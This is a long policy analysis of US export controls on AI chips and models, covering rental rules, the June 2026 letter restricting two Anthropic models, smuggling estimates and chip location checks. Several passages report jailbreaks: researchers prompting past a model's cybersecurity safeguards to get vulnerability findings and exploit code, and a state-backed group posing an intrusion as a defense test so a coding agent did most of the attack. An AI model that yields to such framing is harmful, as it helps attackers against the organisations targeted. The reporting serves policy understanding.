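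A cluster of 758 H100s, just under the threshold, could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train it on H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same cluster would need more than ten years to train a model that took 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control closed models. This estimate assumes that the cluster runs at 40% of its full speed, a typical figure for training. Full speed at the threshold is 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second (12,000,000 divided by 16).

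The threshold therefore seems well suited to stopping Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad while still letting universities and small companies rent chips. It is less suited to stopping Chinese companies from running models. A training run is hard to split across unconnected sites because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but a company can easily answer users' questions from ten sites with 700 H100s each.

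BIS anticipated some of this by adding together the compute of "linked data centers", which are sites that their operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two buildings that work together as one cluster would count as one data center, while sites that have different operators and share only a customer seem to count separately. The law firm Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies that have to comply, names the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key issues for industry to comment on. It suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

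TPP is also a measure of speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that uses 700 H100s for a year is under the threshold, even though it gets about 255 times as much computing as one that exceeds the threshold by using 1,000 for a day.

### The five countries

The second part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Exports to a longer list of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, already required a license. Poland and Switzerland, whose chip imports the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped, have no country-wide license requirement.

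Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the country license, provided that the sellers or buyers report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exclusion doesn't extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license if it rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

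The table shows how the two parts combine when someone wants to send new H100s to a data center.

| Data center | H100s it will rent to Chinese companies | License for the use? | License for the country? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 0 | No | Yes |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 0 | No | No, with reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes | No, with reports |
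| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 | No | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 1,000 | Yes | No |

The first and third rows are awkward for Washington because two data centers in the same town, with the same customers and neither serving China, face different rules depending on who owns them. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, calls this a "two-tier operating environment" that favors Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators. The rules differ because BIS can punish American companies more easily, but the difference also gives those companies a considerable commercial advantage.

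### What happens to existing services?

A data center that was already providing significant compute to Chinese companies has until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because BIS normally treats operating without a required license as a violation punishable by fines or prosecution, whereas here it threatens to withhold future shipments.

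The wording may reflect doubt about how far back BIS can apply its controls. Morrison Foerster says that in the rule BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Garekar reports that serving Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent was not illegal before the rule. The government's argument is probably stronger for chips that an operator bought specifically for one Chinese customer. BIS describes its older control as covering exports "for" companies headquartered in China, and a data center that orders 10,000 chips to fill a single ByteDance contract is arguably buying them for ByteDance. It is much harder to argue that a data center with hundreds of customers, one of them Chinese, bought its chips for that customer.

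### Can BIS regulate renting at all?

BIS attached the new condition to the export or transfer of the chip, which the Export Control Reform Act clearly lets it control, rather than claiming a general power over cloud computing. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

This approach appears to leave a gap in the United States. A data center in Virginia that buys chips from Nvidia exports nothing, so section 744.24 gives BIS no obvious way to stop it from renting them to a Chinese company. The Remote Access Security Act would address this by letting BIS control remote access to chips wherever they are. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, sending it to the Senate. A new law would also be harder to challenge in court than a new interpretation of an existing law, and harder for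 a later administration to undo.

The rule also had an unusual origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS did not explain the arrangement. It could mean that the White House wanted to move faster than BIS did, or that BIS wanted it known whose idea the rule was. Who wrote the rule matters because BIS staff will have to interpret it and decide on the applications.

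BIS also issued it without first asking for public comments. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or the list of countries.

### Reactions

China objected within a day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to understandings between the two governments, according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), from the state-run Global Times.

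The Southeast Asian governments that responded were careful not to defend renting to China. A Singapore government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore was also talking to US officials about "trusted access" for its own companies, which suggests it hopes for an exclusion like the American one.

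Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless said operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A few days before the rule came out, the government said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of powerful chips. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the American measures to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers across the region and to hit Malaysia hardest.

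Ong's prediction implies that Chinese customers account for a good part of that demand. If so, much of the region's building boom resulted from the earlier chip controls, which sent Chinese companies abroad to look for compute.

### Is it better to rent chips to China than to sell them?

There is a reasonable case for renting. A chip in Osaka stays under a friendly government's jurisdiction. The customer can't take it apart, resell it or give it to a weapons laboratory, and the operator can see how many chips the customer uses and when. In a crisis the operator could cut off service the same day, while nobody could recall an H200 already sold to a buyer in Shenzhen. A military user would also have good reason to keep secret work off a foreign company's computers.

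The threat of losing access to chips is weaker once a customer has finished training a model, because the customer no longer needs the chips that trained it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which the customer can copy to China in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Cutting off access after that would keep the customer from training another model on those chips, but the Chinese military could still run the copied one on chips in China. The threat is stronger against a company that runs its models abroad, because its service would slow down or stop as soon as it lost the chips.

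Until November 2026, the United States had little legal power to cut off Chinese companies that rented chips abroad. BIS had said that its rules did not cover renting, so it could pressure a Malaysian operator to drop a commercial customer but could not easily order it to. During those years, renting arguably gave Chinese companies the compute. If the aim was to hold back Chinese AI in general, the rented clusters worked against it.

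The remote access rule makes the case for renting more plausible, since BIS can now approve some rentals, refuse others and attach conditions. BIS's threat to withhold future chips should work on an operator that plans to stay in business, because the best chips double in speed about every 18 months and customers will want the new ones. The threat should work much less well on a company set up to buy chips once, for one Chinese customer. BIS could put such a company on the Entity List, but the chips it already had would keep running.

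For any one chip, though, a rental that BIS can end is safer than a sale, which it can't reverse. By that reasoning, BIS should be more willing to license 1,000 H200s for a Chinese customer to rent in Osaka than 1,000 for a buyer in Shanghai. It now reviews both case by case.

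## Can an AI model be placed under export control?

An AI model is a file of parameters, also called weights, which makes it much harder to control than a chip. One leaked copy is enough to defeat the control because whoever has it can make more, although running them still takes chips.

Most people who use a commercial model never receive its weights. They type a question, or their software sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers return an answer. The weights stay on those computers, and the developer can cut off a user's access at any time. BIS's old position on rented chips was that using a distant computer is not an export, and that seemed to cover using a model this way too.

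Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the files after that, and National Law Review explains that the EAR does not cover "published" software and technology. So a developer might need a license to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them worldwide.

### The first attempt: 4E091

BIS first tried to control models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, about what 29,000 H100s can perform in 100 days at 40% of full speed. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a developer needed a license to send such weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for the 18 close allies and partners and denial for everyone else.

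The entry also covered model weights produced in foreign data centers with controlled American chips, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A French company that trained a large closed model in France on H100s, for example, would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

Published open-weight models were exempt, and they could also raise the threshold for controlling closed ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that 4E091 did not cover any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published one. If a Chinese company had published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, BIS would have stopped controlling every closed model below that figure. This is sensible, since there is little point in withholding what a rival can download. But the number of operations doesn't fully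 determine how capable a model is, because a developer with better methods can get a more capable model from the same number.

The rule left ordinary use alone. Its guidelines for approved data centers said that API access was not prohibited.

Companies never had to comply with 4E091, because the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule first. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS did not formally remove the entry until November 2026. It was therefore still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department decided to restrict two models in June 2026, but the department used other powers.

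### The letter to Anthropic

The American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

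On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, so the letter also covered many of Anthropic's own engineers in the United States.

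Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip and equipment sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

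- A section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A section of the EAR on goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second is an odd basis for an order that treated Canadians and Russians alike.

On June 26, Lutnick sent another letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

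### Why did the government act?

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

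Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a large financial interest in this argument, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

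The tests are good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but they don't show whether a worse one was coming. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had written that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. An official who took that seriously might reasonably want the model offline. But the same reasoning would apply to any model with comparable abilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to send similar letters to other companies.

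The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of review makes it harder to rule out that a grudge motivated the letter.

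Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests.

### Did anyone export anything?

The letter's legal basis depended on treating a conversation with a model as a transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". Under the EAR, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access does not count as release, and a Fable user never sees the weights.

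The department's best answer is probably distillation, or training a second model on the first one's replies. If enough questions can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access resembles slowly transferring the model. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on foreigners in the United States covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. BIS doesn't treat sharing object code as a release, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

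Rozenshtein, a law professor, also considers the theory that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR defines technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer. Under this theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were so weak that only a complete cutoff would suffice.

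If access isn't an export, the letter covered little more than the weights. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". It would then mainly have stopped Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company needed to fix the flaw. A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to strike down.

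### OpenAI gets a request

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without using an export control. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview for a small group on June 26, but said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". After the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, the administration lifted its restrictions (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9.

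The request kept most Americans and most foreigners from using GPT-5.6, and the government could make it without deciding what counts as an export. An executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, and the request was voluntary. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market, so it was under considerable pressure to comply.

### What did other countries conclude?

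Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey conclude that access to the best AI is now a privilege that the United States can withdraw in days, even from allies. They think training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly all governments, and recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models in reserve.

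Competitors saw an opportunity. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised access without borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that none of this was a coincidence.

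The letter probably prompted the sales pitches, but it did not cause Z.ai's release, because Z.ai can't have trained a large model overnight. Rio had almost certainly started before the letter too. These accounts include no example of a government or large company dropping an American model because of the ban. Few customers had to switch, because Anthropic's older models kept running and the ban lasted 18 days.

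Any effect is more likely to appear slowly, in contracts. Spencer Fane advised companies to make AI suppliers show that they could provide a substitute if a model became unavailable. A bank that follows this advice may keep buying from Anthropic for years, but it will be able to leave more easily.

### Is it worth controlling models?

Some models can do serious harm, and chip rules don't stop a foreign spy from using a finished one. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work after the hackers presented the attack as a test of defenses. The hackers needed only access to the model, not a copy of its weights, so an export control on weights, such as 4E091, would not have stopped them. A ban on foreign users might have failed too, because a spy can lie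 about nationality. Anthropic caught the group by monitoring how it used the model.

Withholding the best closed models still denied attackers a useful capability in the summer of 2026, although opponents of controls say that determined attackers will simply download an open-weight model. That July, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show roughly what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. The advantage may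 not last, since Kimi K3 was already well ahead of the previous best open-weight model.

An export rule can protect model weights from theft only by making security a condition of approval, because thieves don't apply for licenses. Under the 2025 guidelines, approved data centers had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights, with stricter rules if someone could extract the whole file within six months. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes a leak of about 63 kilobytes a second, which would be easy to miss in a busy data center. But the rule imposed no such duties on a developer that kept its weights in the United States and sought no approval.

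Graylin and Rosenwasser's main objection is that sudden cutoffs teach other countries not to depend on American AI. Much of that damage came from how the government acted. 4E091 had a published threshold, four months' notice and favorable treatment for allies, while Lutnick's letter had none of these. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models, if Congress creates a fair and open process for using it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also calls for a standard way to evaluate risks, with remedies in proportion to them.

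A better process would make cutoffs rarer and easier to predict, which might satisfy a company in Toronto that wants a few weeks to switch suppliers. It would do less for a government planning its cyber defenses, because the United States could still withdraw the model in a crisis. That government has a reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even a weaker one, and the leading publishers of downloadable models are now Chinese.

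## How many restricted chips reach China anyway?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100s' worth of restricted chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found, then estimate how many went undetected.

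These figures cover chips physically in China and exclude those that Chinese companies rented abroad. Such renting was mostly legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds the two together. The total makes sense as a measure of the compute China can use, but it would overstate smuggling.

### The estimates, year by year

CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 reached China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling probably grew a great deal between the two years, but the estimation method also changed. The first figure was a best guess from scattered reports, and the second came from a model that extrapolated from known cases.

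The table gives central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's comparison. H100-equivalents are based on a chip's speed with 8-bit numbers, so one B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

| Year | Estimate by | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | CNAS | Hundreds to low thousands | Not given |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
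| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first adds up public allegations about chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that number to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had found about a quarter of all diversion. The result was about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024,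 Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The second estimate came to about 700,000.

The assumption that investigators find a quarter of all diversion matters most in the seller-side estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may differ from those for chip smuggling. If investigators had found half instead, the estimate of 530,000 would fall by about half.

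Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine-tenths of the list of allegations. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026. In December, prosecutors charged a businessman who they say worked with both Megaspeed and people at Super Micro, so the list may count some servers twice. The overlap could be small, since Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025.

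Far fewer chips appear in public records. The research nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so its totals are a minimum.

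### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity to run have ended up in China, but gives no years or method alongside that total.

Including the chip's share of the server, an H100 draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8. The 1.5 gigawatts in the SemiAnalysis estimate could therefore power roughly 1.2 million H100s, or 840,000 B200s, which are as fast as 1.9 million H100s. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling, the totals are somewhat lower. These totals are two to three times Epoch AI's central estimate, which covers chips smuggled only through the end of 2025. If smuggling continued through 2026 at Epoch AI's central estimate of the 2025 rate, the total would now be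 about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to the low end of the SemiAnalysis figure.

### What trade records can show

Nanos and colleagues support their claim with public trade statistics. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Most of that gap could exist without any smuggling, because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and a dealer there sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. This is legal for ordinary servers, which the customs category includes. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points.

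They therefore use prices to estimate how many of the servers are AI servers. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the average jumped in 2026. Suppose an ordinary server costs $15,000 and one with eight AI chips costs $450,000. For the average to reach $400,000, almost nine in ten would have to be AI servers. If the AI servers were instead racks of 72 chips at $3 million each, they would be only 13% of the units but 97% of the value. In both cases, nearly all of the money is going to AI hardware.

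Price is weaker evidence of where the hardware ended up. Nanos and colleagues compare the average price with that of servers sent to the United States, which suggests that their data cover Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia and Indonesia. Both countries have large data centers that need AI servers. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, and noted that buyers were also stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. Some of those servers were surely bound for data centers in Malaysia, including ones that rented to Chinese customers.

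Chinese import records are better evidence because they cover goods that actually entered China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Nanos and colleagues say that many of the 2026 shipments are direct imports into China at prices typical of AI servers. Servers at those prices weren't necessarily smuggled, because Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China for much of 2024 and 2025, and BIS has been able to license H200s since January 2026. Licensed H200s should pass through the United States for testing, so they are unlikely to explain servers arriving from Malaysia, but they could account for some of the rest.

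Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, so the public statistics account for at most about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or other routes. SemiAnalysis believes that reexports from the United States are the largest source, but it shares the details only with paying subscribers.

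A narrower comparison leaves less room for innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Country-of-origin rules could explain part of the gap, for instance if Malaysian-made servers went through Singapore first. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers, they would contain around 65,000 to 85,000 chips, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in those years.

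### The prosecutions

Criminal cases give firmer numbers, but the amounts in the headlines are often much larger than the amounts known to have reached China.

In December 2025, the Justice Department unsealed a case against Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors believe about $50 million worth reached China, according to the local news site Covering Katy. Hsu and the company had pleaded guilty in October 2025, and Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026. The government charged two other men and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

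The next big case was about 16 times as large. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of servers, containing H200s and B200s, through a company in Southeast Asia. In the indictment, prosecutors traced $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025. They argue that much more reached China, because the Southeast Asian company had nowhere to put most of the servers it bought.

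One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. The third, former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals".

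In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers also stopped 72 AI servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Together with the Hao Global seizure, that is about $63 million, compared with about $14 billion for Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling through 2025, assuming $30,000 a chip.

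### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, the Singapore company with a reported $12 billion in Nvidia deals, is the hardest case to classify because it rents out chips and allegedly diverts them too. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and that Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but they could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. The 86,000 were not smuggled, even if Chinese customers rented all of them.

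On December 8, 2026, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses Shao of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranging the servers' shipment to China, and conspiring with Liaw and Chang. Shao is also a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that its business was lawful.

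Singapore had also been looking into the company. It held the passport of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, for eight months and asked the United States for help, but got little, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help*. If the sources are right, the US government was slow to use foreign cooperation that it usually has to ask for.

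### What Nvidia's chief executive said

Prosecutors date the $510 million in Super Micro shipments to April and May 2025. That May, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dismissed reports that its best chips were reaching China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, though freight companies move heavier things every day. He also said that buyers monitored themselves carefully.

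Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, when he said with regret that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. He also told Congress that week that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The indictment of Shao came five days after the Senate hearing.

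He may not have known in 2025. Nvidia's accounts showed where customers were billed more than where the chips went. In its 2025 fiscal year, it billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore, 18% of its revenue, while shipments to Singapore were less than 2%. But American newspapers had been reporting on China's market in smuggled chips since 2024, so it was wrong to say there was "no evidence", even if he had seen none himself. Nvidia also had a large financial interest in the answer, because it was arguing for looser controls.

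His denials may have affected policy. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his remarks had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's licenses for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). By December, Nvidia had delayed its quarterly report while it examined possible export violations.

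### Who checks, and could the chips report where they are?

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Its 500 to 600 staff also handle licenses and investigations for every other product it controls. For years, it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. More inspectors would help, but a visit only shows where the chips are on that day.

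The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would allow advanced chips to be exported only if they included a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the border, can answer that quickly. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A quick reply rules out Shenzhen, but a slow one might only mean a bad connection, so someone would still have to investigate.

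Nvidia's main objection is that government-mandated controls inside chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, which would be disastrous if attackers controlled it, but a weaker one against a signed reply that reveals only a chip's rough location. Nvidia itself developed optional location software in late 2025.

Buyers may not distinguish a location check from a backdoor. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. The Indonesian or Saudi government might also dislike hardware that reports to a server under American influence, and Huawei could use this in its sales pitch. The loss in American exports is hard to estimate, but it would probably be smaller if the check revealed only which country a chip was in and the buyer's own government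 could see the results.

Location checks would also miss older chips whose owners refuse to install the software. And they don't show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company was renting it without a license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible hardware measures, including meters that would record how much computing a chip does. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such measures fully, and another 4 years to put them into enough machines.

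Even an imperfect location check would remove some of the guesswork from the smuggling estimates. If checks confirmed that 95% of the chips sold to Southeast Asian data centers were still there, at most 5% of them could have been diverted, and that limit would not depend on the detection rate for tax evasion.

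## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI models by a few months. A more exact estimate is hard because nobody can observe a China without the controls. Chinese companies also have less money than American ones, and Beijing has sometimes discouraged them from buying American chips that Washington allowed them to buy, so the controls are only part of the reason they have fewer chips.

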